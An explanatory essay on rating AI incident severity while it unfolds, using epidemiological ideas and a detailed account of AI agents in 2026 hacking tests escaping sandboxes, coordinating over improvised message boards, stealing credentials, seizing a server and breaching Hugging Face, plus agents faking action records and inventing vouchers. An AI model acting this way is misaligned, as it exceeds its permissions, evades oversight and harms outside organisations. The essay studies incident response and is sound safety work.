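# Judging the severity of an AI incident while it is still unfolding

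## What responders must judge, and why early evidence misleads

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or helps to cause harm, whether because the system failed or because someone misused it. The harm may be an injury, a disrupted power grid, a breach of someone's rights or damage to property. These examples correspond to the main categories in the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. An incident's severity is the total harm it does or will do, which depends on both the harm in each instance and the number of instances. Investigators may be able to establish the severity a year later, but responders need to judge it in the first hours or days, when most of the harm has either not happened yet or not come to light.

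Suppose a monitoring tool alerts an on-call engineer at an AI company that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, is probing machines that its task does not involve. The engineer knows little beyond when the probing began and which test the agent belongs to. Nobody has reported any damage. The engineer can stop the test, warn the owners of the machines, or decide to let everything carry on. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a similar case in its technical report on an intrusion by its agents into another company's systems. In June 2026, two weeks before the intrusion, its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop.

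Sometimes there is no alert. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services running generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In those cases the responder starts with a complaint or a news story, and the incident may have been running for some time.

### Four questions inside "how bad is it?"

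To judge how bad an incident is, a responder has to work out how bad each instance of the harm is, how many instances there are, whether that number is still growing, and whether anyone can undo the harm. An incident can be severe by one of these measures and mild by another. A chatbot that talks one user into a fatal overdose and a billing system that overcharges a million customers by two dollars each are both serious, but in different ways, and a responder who treats them alike will send the wrong people.

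The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) provide a precedent for most of this list. Under them, companies judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character", meaning how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. The principles don't include growth, which responders to a live incident must also judge, though a company reviewing its suppliers once a year can perhaps leave it out.

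Incidents are hard to count when one model does the same harm in many separate deployments, because responders could treat that as one incident or many. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with when an incident begins and ends. Two responders who count differently can report totals for the same events that differ a thousandfold.

Epidemiologists describe growth with the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. If it is 2, ten cases lead to 20 more, and those lead to another 40. If it is 0.5, ten cases lead to five. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (2019) cautions against treating the number as a measure of how ill people get.

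Some AI incidents spread from case to case, for instance when agents copy a harmful trick from one another, but many do not. A person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot does not pass it on to the chatbot's next user; the number of victims grows because more people are using the product. For these incidents, the quantity to watch is exposure, the number of opportunities for harm to occur, such as users, conversations or deployed systems. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 dangerous answers in a million conversations one month and 20 in four million the next. The count has doubled, but the danger per conversation has halved. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes exposure and the danger per conversation with people's readiness to notice and report incidents.

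Responders must judge separately whether anyone can undo the harm, because "fixed" can mean several things. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) divides this question into layers: whether responders can contain the incident, regain control of the system, restore the technical state and, last, restore the state of society. A company can often rebuild a deleted database from a backup, but it has no way to recall a database that someone has copied.

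### Harm done and harm to come

Realised harm is harm that has already happened, whether or not anyone has found it. Potential harm is harm the incident could still do if nobody stops it. The OECD draws a similar line between an AI incident, which has led to harm, and an AI hazard, which plausibly could. Realised and potential harm can differ so much that a responder who gives a single number for both will mislead somebody. For example, Gomez and colleagues rated a case in which a platform for AI agents had exposed a database. On a five-level scale, they put the harm done at 2 to 3 and the harm an attacker could have done with the data at 4 to 5.

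Undiscovered harm differs from potential harm because it has already happened, but the two are easy to confuse because neither appears in the record. The distinction matters because stopping the system prevents potential harm but does not help people it has already hurt whom nobody has found.

When an incident seems to be ending, responders can also mistake a lull in reports for containment. An incident is contained only when it can no longer spread or do new harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a harm that nobody has yet observed as a case of "absence of evidence", which is weaker than evidence that the harm is absent. In the paper's data on 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, drawn mostly from press coverage, the average delay before a report was 170 days. With delays that long, a month without new reports is poor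 evidence that an incident is contained.

It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Microsoft, describing how it responds to AI incidents, says that staff may not be able to verify a change in a model's behaviour immediately, as they could with an ordinary software patch. To call an incident contained, a responder therefore needs a reason why it cannot continue, such as revoked passwords, a closed network route or a system that is switched off, and not just a lack of further signs of it.

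### Why the first numbers are wrong

Epidemiologists have long had to rate the severity of outbreaks from delayed and partial counts, and the early figures for several outbreaks can be compared with the final ones. Mengesha and colleagues add that AI systems resemble pathogens in that they reach populations of unknown size, exposure to them is hard to measure, and reporting is patchy.

Suppose an AI agent has leaked the bank logins of an unknown number of people, and the bank has identified 100 of them. Thieves have emptied the accounts of 2. Another 38 changed their passwords in time and are safe. The outcome for the other 60 is not yet known. Responders must still estimate what share of the victims will suffer serious harm.

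RAND's *Estimates of COVID-19's Fatality Rate Might Change. And Then Change Again* (2020) describes a disease with 2 deaths, 38 recoveries and 60 patients still sick. If the 100 known victims of an AI incident were split the same way, dividing 2 by 100 would give 2%, which assumes that all 60 open cases will end well. Dividing 2 by the 40 settled cases would give 5%, which assumes that the open cases will turn out like the settled ones. There is little evidence for either assumption at this stage. The final share of bad outcomes among these 100 people could be anything from 2%, if all 60 open cases end well, to 62%, if none does.

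This problem is called right-censoring, which means that some outcomes have not yet happened at the time of the count. It lowers the 2% figure. Its effect on the 5% figure depends on which outcomes are known first. *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020), a World Health Organization brief, explains this effect for deaths and recoveries. If thieves use the logins within an hour while customers take weeks to confirm that they are safe, bad outcomes are overrepresented among the settled cases and 5% is too high. If the thieves wait months to use the logins, 5% is too low.

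Now the bank searches its records and finds 50 more people whose logins leaked, none of whom has lost anything. The share with serious harm falls to 2 in 150, or 1.3%. Customers tend to call the bank only when money is missing, so the first list over-represented the people who were harmed most. This is ascertainment bias, the distortion caused by some cases being more likely to come to light than others. The lower share is only partly good news, because the number of emptied accounts is still 2 and the leak is 50% larger than anyone had thought.

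Suppose, finally, that 6 of the 60 open cases end badly. The total is then 8 in 150, or 5.3%, which is close to the early figure of 5% only because two errors happened to cancel. The early figure was too low for the 100 people the bank first knew about, since the true share among them was 8%. But the bank had also missed 50 unharmed people, and leaving them out pushed up its estimate for victims as a whole.

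Epidemiologists use a different term for the death rate with each of these denominators. The case fatality ratio is the share of identified cases that end in death, and the infection fatality ratio is the same share for all infections, identified or not. If we count an emptied account as a death, the bank's final figures are 8% for identified cases (counting only the first list) and 5.3% for everyone. The two ratios can differ by far more in real outbreaks. WHO reported in August 2020 that national case fatality ratios for COVID-19 ranged from below 0.1% to above 25%, while estimates of the infection fatality ratio, which drew on antibody surveys, were converging on roughly 0.5% to 1%.

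Right-censoring distorts fatality estimates most when an outbreak is growing fast, which is also when the decision is most urgent. In *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) work through a disease whose cases double every two weeks and whose deaths are recorded three weeks after the corresponding cases. Cases grow by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, in those three weeks, so dividing today's deaths by today's cases gives a fatality rate 2.8 times too low. A disease that kills 10% of its cases would appear to kill about 3.5%. The error was of similar size for SARS, a respiratory disease, in 2003. RAND notes that the estimate during the outbreak was about 4% and that the final figure was just under 10%.

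Changing the denominator does not solve this problem. *A novel cohort analysis approach to determining the case fatality rate* compares the two simple ratios and finds that deaths divided by all confirmed cases starts low and rises, while deaths divided by settled cases starts very high and falls. They meet at the correct rate only when the outbreak is over. Ge and Sun (2020), in *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time*, simulated three methods and found all of them biased early on. Statisticians can correct for the delay when they know how long outcomes usually take, as some did for COVID-19 in early 2020, but nobody may know this for a new kind of AI incident.

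Ascertainment bias is also less predictable for AI than for disease. The missing cases of an infection are mostly mild, but Mengesha and colleagues observe that databases of AI incidents built from news reports favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harm. Slow harm can still be grave, so a responder cannot assume that undiscovered victims have been harmed less severely than the known ones.

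### False alarms and missed catastrophes

A responder can err by stopping a system that was doing no harm, or by leaving one running that goes on to do great harm. The second error is usually worse because the harm may be irreversible. A needless stop loses working time, money and some goodwill, but the system can start again the next day.

An alert that is probably harmless can still justify stopping the system. Let p be the probability that a catastrophe is coming, M the harm from missing it, and F the harm from a false alarm. If stopping the system would prevent the catastrophe, then stopping is the better bet whenever p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or equivalently whenever p exceeds F / (F + M). If the catastrophe would do 99 times as much harm as the false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so a responder who is 95% sure that the alert is harmless should still stop the system.

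A responder who follows this calculation and acts on every 1% chance will be wrong 99 times in 100, and colleagues will notice. Sidhu and colleagues describe how large volumes of alerts already burden the people who have to check them. F can also be large, since switching off a system that a hospital depends on can itself hurt people. The argument for stopping early is strongest where stopping does little harm and is easy to reverse, so it helps to build systems that staff can pause easily.

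WHO's emergency rules treat responding too little as a worse mistake than responding too much. Under the no-regrets policy in its staff manual (WHO, 2024), the organisation provides staff and money at the onset of an emergency "even if it is later realized that less is required". The policy covers only spending in the first three months, and managers must still document and justify what they spend at the time. OpenAI adopted a similar default after the 2026 intrusion. It expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false positive.

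Besides stopping a system, responders can escalate the incident by passing it to people with more authority, resources or reach. Gomez and colleagues argue that three conditions together justify escalating before anyone has confirmed harm: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the source of the danger and its results. Requiring that harm be likely is stricter than the 1% threshold above. The stricter standard is defensible because they have international escalation in mind, and a false alarm among governments does much more harm than a paused test.

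All of these decisions rest on a provisional rating, a severity level that responders assign while the incident is running and revise as evidence arrives. Its purpose is to settle whom to wake, whom to warn and what to switch off, not to pass judgment on the incident or whoever caused it. Colleagues can fairly judge the rating only against the evidence available that day, since a high rating that later comes down was not necessarily a mistake and a low one that holds up may have been a lucky guess. To do that, they need the evidence written down beside the rating. For the leaked bank logins, a usable first entry might read, "Two accounts emptied, 60 outcomes open, search for further victims not yet begun. Treat as serious, and review when the search is done."

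## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion, May to August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told them to do this. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible on July 20, a week after the intrusion had ended.

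Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report, which includes a log of events timed to the minute, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by an organisation that tests AI models. Both were published on August 26. We can use them to compare what OpenAI's staff knew on a given day with what the agents were doing. Staff had five occasions to judge the severity of the incident between late May and July 20. On the first four they underrated it or, as far as published accounts show, did not rate it at all.

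### Late May: agents leave notes for one another

The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments designed to keep them apart from one another and, in many cases, off the internet. They fetched software packages from one shared server. On May 12 an agent left a note on this server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

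Around that date an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any rating, escalation or other action in response. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or appreciate why it mattered.

The team apparently missed a good deal of activity. Agents had been writing files to the server since April 20. On May 26 itself, agents on an unrelated job picked up six access tokens (strings that work like passwords) that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public web, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion, but its agents were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts 46 days before they first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running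 log of such cases, lists another from the same month, in which OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Outside researchers revealed that attack in September.

There was also a slower effect, because OpenAI was training a research model during the weeks when the board and the internet access were available. That model later did most of the damage at Hugging Face. When OpenAI reviewed the training records afterwards, it found that agents had learned to improvise channels for talking to each other and that the training had rewarded them for it. A responder estimating in May how much harm was still to come would have had to consider what the model was learning, which they could not have found out by inspecting the server.

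### June 27: an alert with an innocent explanation

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons, so this account of their thinking is a guess. Responders would expect a port sweep during a hacking test because it is one of the first things a hacker does. Once they knew where the probing came from, they had an innocent explanation for the alert. That explanation ruled out an outside attacker but left open how far the agents could get, which is the question that bears on severity.

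On the evening of June 26, the day before the alert, the agents had already obtained administrator rights on the package server and created two administrator accounts for themselves. By June 29 they were running their own commands on it. A check of the server's account list on June 27 might well have revealed this access. Responders discovered it on July 5, nine days after the agents gained it, and only because the server had crashed.

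### July 5 to 7: a repair and a restart

The server crashed late on July 4, overloaded by the agents' traffic. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. This time they quickly took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the routes they had found and reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. A rebuilt server was running less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7.

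Restarting made sense only if the incident was contained. The responders had some reason to think it was, because they had blocked specific routes, and on July 6 three attempts by agents to reach outside addresses had failed. But just after midnight UTC on July 8, within about a day of the restart, an agent reached the internet by another route. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

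The repairs had closed the known ways out but had not removed the reason agents kept looking for them. In OpenAI's own testing, no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR notes that the test's creators put the share of impossible tasks at 30 to 40%. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget for attempting it tends to end up searching its surroundings for another way to score. OpenAI worked out its figures after the intrusion, so its responders did not have them on July 7.

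OpenAI could have tested the repair by running a few agents for a day while somebody watched the outgoing traffic. This would have cost little and might have caught the escape of July 8. Health authorities have formal rules for declaring an outbreak over (see the section on Ebola), but OpenAI mentions no comparable condition for restarting the evaluations.

### July 16 to 17: the wrong question

Over the next few days the agents moved on to Hugging Face. On July 10 one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On July 11 agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on July 13 by cutting off their access, and OpenAI did not notice any of it while it was happening.

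Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and disclosed it publicly on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to a swarm of autonomous agents that seemed to run on security-research software. The company did not know which AI model was behind them. It named two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, but did not consider that the attack might have come from an AI company's own test.

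OpenAI, which was the source of the breach, contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether its own data had been affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), whose timeline comes from a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates this contact to July 16, but OpenAI's later report gives July 17.

Most Hugging Face customers had no reason to ask anything else, but OpenAI had a little more information. Its responders had found twelve days earlier that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal server. The public notice now described a swarm of agents with security-research software. OpenAI could have checked whether the two events were connected by searching its evaluation records for contact with Hugging Face. Such a search can be quick. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes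 one that began on July 23 and had found all three of its incidents by the next day. By July 17 it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but an answer that day could have spared OpenAI what happened on July 19.

### July 19 to 20: five and a half hours

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about odd behaviour by accounts belonging to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. The log shows that in between, the agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage by 14:43, took control of the machine the server ran on at 15:59, and created another administrator account at 16:48. One of the agents solved its test at 17:34.

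If the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards had applied to this alert, it would have required a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents had read the secrets. This comparison slightly favors the rule, because OpenAI wrote the rule for alerts from a different kind of monitoring, which reads the agents' reasoning.

Responders discovered the link to Hugging Face on July 20. They found credentials for Hugging Face's systems among the files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. The name of OpenAI's package server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI told the public the next day.

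By July 23, staff had reported that all work using the research model and closely related models had stopped. But on July 29 they found one more version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down too.

The June 27 alert came 14 days before the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face and 22 days before the July 19 alert. The internal team had first seen the board in late May, 54 days before July 19. Whenever OpenAI decided that something was serious, the technical work took hours. The server was offline the same day responders found the compromise, and the runs began to stop on the day of the second alert. Nearly all of the lost time passed while people who had seen part of the problem had not yet rated it as serious, or had not told anyone who would.

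### How the known extent changed

The details took six weeks to become public. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline in late July, and Fortune (2026) reported from it that most of the agents' actions had failed. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covered the main news from it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* tracked smaller corrections, such as OpenAI's later statement that its next model, Astra, had not been involved.

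| Date (2026) | Source | Extent known by then |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | A limited set of internal datasets and several credentials; more than 17,000 logged events; AI model unknown; effect on customers still under assessment |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's own, under test |
| By July 28 | Hugging Face's timeline, in Fortune | About 17,600 actions, most of them unsuccessful |
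| August 5 to 6 | OpenAI's talk, in Axios | Agents had also breached OpenAI's own systems |
| By August 16 | Dubach | Agents had made limited use of four accounts on other outside services |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (machines that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories |
| August 26 | METR | Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack; more than 70,000 messages and files |

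The number of actions hardly changed, because Hugging Face had its own log of them from the start. The large new numbers came from the attacking side, which Hugging Face could not see. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the incident as much larger than people had believed, with 700 agents instead of "one or two". The earlier figure probably confuses agents with models. OpenAI has identified two models in the intrusion, and one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. Hugging Face lost the same data whether one agent took it or 700 did. The higher count matters more for potential harm, since it shows how quickly agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could combine their efforts.

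Hugging Face's first notice understated the theft of credentials, which did bear on the harm done. It reported "several credentials", but OpenAI later said the agents had taken database passwords, keys to Hugging Face's source code and cloud accounts, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. Hugging Face had said in the notice that its assessment was incomplete, and it had begun replacing secrets beyond those it knew the agents had touched. That precaution protected against undetected thefts better than an accurate count would have.

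Throughout the incident, the agents did much less harm than they could have, and two of their actions were near misses. They got into a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed a change to it, but the proposal closed without reaching any released software. At OpenAI, they replaced a trusted piece of software with a doctored copy, but OpenAI found no sign that anything had run it. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face was lucky in this, and the severity rating of the next such incident should not assume that an agent will do the same.

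### What METR could and could not check

METR's review is the only independent check on any of this, and its scope was narrow. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two, after OpenAI twice invited them back to see more data. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the sightings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Nearly all the records the team read were from July 7 or later. By agreement, the review also did not cover the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how OpenAI handled its investigation. The review confirms a good deal about what the agents did and how they worked together, but it cannot confirm the figure of 41 workers and does not address whether staff should have acted in June.

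The counts of agents also have limits. OpenAI chose the roughly 1,200 transcripts in its main dataset by searching for agents that had used the main message board, so the dataset would miss any agent that took part without using that board. This ascertainment bias is probably small. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and concluded that the dataset held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 7% of the transcripts contained passages in which agents had faked the record of their own actions, though the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests.

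The three reviewers had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion. METR says that the agents made errors the team did not catch for some time, and that it cannot rule out that the agents lied. METR also discloses that OpenAI could remove non-public material from the review, though it reports that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note. It acknowledges that the team knew a harsh review might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

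### Other developers look back

OpenAI's announcement prompted other organisations to check their own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found six, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. In the worst case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it to them, so they did not have to break out of anything. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

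Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, again after an error had given it internet access. Meta did not say how many runs it had reviewed. According to Willison, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, and Google knew by July but did not confirm the hacks until September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. The reporting rules discussed later, including US guidance of October 2026, bear on whether a developer should be free to make that judgment itself.

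The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, detected its incident while it was still happening. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network on July 28. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. However, the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since July 25, and had invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI eventually found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and no resulting harm.

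AISI was faster than OpenAI, taking one hour rather than five and a half, but its staff had an easier decision to make. They had only 122 runs to consider, and they very soon had proof that an agent was acting against people outside AISI. On July 19, OpenAI's responders were looking at odd behaviour on an internal server, and tens of thousands of agents had been launched over the preceding days.

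### More incidents, or more people looking?

Announcements of AI agents attacking real organisations bunched together after July 21 mostly because people had started to look for such attacks. When the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reviewed Anthropic's disclosure, it cautioned that two announcements in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry. More announcements followed through October, but their dates are a bad guide to when the events took place. Anthropic's earliest case was from April and Google's three were from May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records and reported in October that OpenAI agents had been active on its sites. Willison dates the first edits there to about May 12.

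Several of the cases also involved the same contractor, Irregular, which runs hacking tests for AI developers. It was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the four developers' reports may not be independent signs of a problem with AI models. If much of the trouble came from how Irregular set up its tests, the reports are weaker evidence of a problem with the models and stronger evidence of one with Irregular.

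Measuring whether the danger itself was growing would require the number of incidents per run for each month, with the same search applied to every month. Nobody has published that. Anthropic comes closest, with six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it does not split the total by month. AISI found ten in 122, or one in 12. That rate is about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's, but the two are not comparable as measures of danger. AISI gave its agents open internet access on purpose and counted unsuccessful attempts, and some of its prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and its total includes every run in which access was possible.

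There is no usable denominator for the others. Meta's statement doesn't give one, and neither does Google's account as Willison relays it. OpenAI says it reviewed millions of runs, but not how many involved an intrusion into someone else's systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a METR list of 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results. This count of known cases will rise as long as people keep searching, regardless of how the models behave.

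One piece of evidence does point to a real increase, though it covers only one training run at one company. OpenAI went back and reviewed the earlier and later stages of a run that fed into the research model. As training went on, agents probed systems outside their task more often. Their unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious kind, such as passing each other data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI used the same review method throughout, so closer scrutiny cannot explain these increases.

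### Were the signs obvious?

Fortune (2026) recounts that after the August reports, critics asked why OpenAI had not shut down the hacking evaluation and paused training once it discovered the message board. Anyone listing the warning signs afterwards could pick out the events that turned out to matter from everything that happened at OpenAI in those weeks. That selection makes the notes between agents, forbidden internet access, port sweep and hijacked server look hard to miss when they are set out in order.

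A fair judgment of the June 27 decision has to count the alerts that were followed by no intrusion. OpenAI has not said how many port sweeps its monitoring flagged in the first half of 2026, or how many of them came to nothing. Suppose that 300 alerts like the one of June 27 arrive in a year and one of them precedes an intrusion. Each alert then has a 1 in 300 chance of being that one, and by the rule in the previous section, stopping the run is worthwhile if an intrusion would do more than 299 times the harm of a needless stop. Pausing one test for a day does little harm compared with a break-in at another company and weeks of emergency work, so the staff may well have been wrong not to stop the run even at those odds. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, they were probably right.

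Harmless cases may have been common. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. This partly excuses the team that saw one in late May, because another board would not have stood out. It also makes the overall picture worse, because a widespread behavior deserves attention even when each case looks trivial, and someone has to be in a position to see all of them.

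The excuse becomes weaker as responders learn more. By the end of June 27, they knew that, beyond the port sweep, agents were coordinating and moving through the network. On July 5 they had a confirmed server takeover. One can fault the July 7 restart without knowing anything about the Hugging Face intrusion. The number of harmless alerts was irrelevant to that decision because this alert had already proved real. Before restarting, responders needed a reason to believe that the agents could not do it again, and blocking the routes the agents had used provided only part of that reason.

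AISI's experience suggests that the underlying misjudgement was not unique to OpenAI. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved, so an assumption that was sound in 2025 could be wrong by 2026.

Hindsight can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses, which reads the agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its search for this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, so one would expect the monitoring to detect it. OpenAI has not said how many false alarms the monitoring would have raised in those weeks.

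### OpenAI's admission and its planned triggers

OpenAI partly agrees with the critics. It writes in its report that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but it does not say which signals or how much earlier the response could have come.

OpenAI's main remedy on this point is a set of triggers, or conditions that require escalation. The triggers will cover attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and bypassing an outside company's security. Each severity level will have its own required response. OpenAI also plans to settle in advance who may pause an activity, who decides whether to warn the people affected, and who approves a restart. It is building a way to end evaluations automatically if on-call staff do not answer.

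With such triggers in a written rule, the staff would have needed only to recognise that a listed condition had occurred and report it, without foreseeing a break-in at another company. In late May the internal team had seen both coordination between agents and internet access from places that should have had none. Had the rule required them to report this, the leaders who knew nothing of the board in July would have heard about it in May. The planned rule on who approves a restart would have made a specific person responsible for the decision of July 7.

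OpenAI chose these triggers knowing what had happened, however, so their fit with this incident proves little. It has not published the severity levels or said how it will distinguish them. If agents improvise message boards as often as the researchers told METR, a trigger for any unauthorised coordination could go off many times a week, and staff would learn to dismiss it, much as they did on June 27. If the trigger covers only serious coordination, someone on call has to judge what is serious, which is the judgement staff got wrong in this incident. OpenAI could find out where to set the threshold by running the draft triggers over its stored records from April to July and counting how often they fire on runs that did not lead to an incident.

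## The 2009 influenza pandemic and the problem of who gets counted

In April 2009 health officials learned that a new H1N1 influenza virus was killing people in Mexico, many of them young. By May 4 Mexico had confirmed 822 cases and 29 deaths, a case fatality ratio of 3.5%. An influenza virus that killed 3.5% of everyone it infected could kill tens of millions of people. The United States had by then confirmed one death. Later estimates put the share of infected people who died at about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Officials knew roughly how many people had died, but as with the harmless alerts at OpenAI, nobody had the denominator, in this case the number of people who had caught the virus.

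### How the estimate fell

Researchers started estimating the number of missed infections within days. Doctors in Mexico were mostly reporting severe cases, so the researchers counted infected travellers returning from Mexico, whom other countries were checking closely. If tourists had caught the virus at the same rate as residents, about 23,000 people in Mexico had caught it by late April. Mexico had 9 confirmed and 92 suspected deaths by April 30. Including all of them gives a ratio of deaths to infections of 0.4%, while including only the confirmed deaths gives 0.04%, so the number of deaths was also uncertain, by about a factor of ten.

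Figures from Mexican hospitals looked much worse. Of 899 patients admitted between late March and June 1, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an independent committee's review of the response, called these statistics alarming. But they cover only people admitted to hospital, and most people with the virus never went to one.

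Severity estimates fell as researchers found ways to include people with mild illness. *The emerging influenza pandemic* (Wilson and Baker, 2009) tried four estimation methods for developed countries. *The severity of pandemic H1N1 influenza in the United States* (Presanis, Lipsitch and colleagues, 2010) combined records from two cities, and *Estimating age-specific cumulative incidence for the 2009 influenza pandemic* (Van Kerkhove, Hirve and colleagues, 2013) pooled blood surveys. The table compares their results with cruder early figures, including one for the United States cited in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013).

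| Date | Who was in the denominator | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| May 4, 2009 | Confirmed cases, Mexico | 3.5% |
| Late April 2009 | Estimated infections, Mexico | 0.4% (range 0.3 to 1.8%) |
| First weeks of the pandemic | Confirmed cases, United States (Reed and colleagues) | 0.3% |
| July 2, 2009 | People with symptoms, developed countries (Wilson and Baker) | 0.0004 to 0.06% |
| April to July 2009 | People with symptoms, United States (Presanis and colleagues) | 0.048% (range 0.026 to 0.096%) |
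| 2013, looking back | All infections, from blood surveys (Van Kerkhove and colleagues) | About 0.02% |

A pandemic with a low fatality ratio can still kill many people. Countries reported about 18,400 confirmed deaths to WHO, but a later modelling study estimated 201,200 deaths from respiratory disease, according to *Study puts global 2009 pandemic H1N1 infection rate at 24%* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. An ordinary influenza season before 2009 killed about as many people, but people under 65 made up roughly a fifth of respiratory deaths in an ordinary season and well over half in 2009.

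### Why the ratio moved when the virus did not

Ascertainment bias makes the first ratio in an outbreak too high. The ratio falls once health services begin testing more widely and find mild cases. If the outbreak keeps growing, laboratories cannot keep up and go back to testing mostly hospital patients, and the ratio rises again.

In a hypothetical city, the virus always sends 2% of infected people to hospital and kills 0.1%. All deaths occur in hospital and within the month, and the laboratory tests every hospital patient. In May it also tests people with mild symptoms.

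| Month | Infections | Hospital patients | Mild cases found | Deaths | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 10 | 10 / 200 = 5% |
| May | 20,000 | 400 | 7,600 | 20 | 20 / 8,000 = 0.25% |
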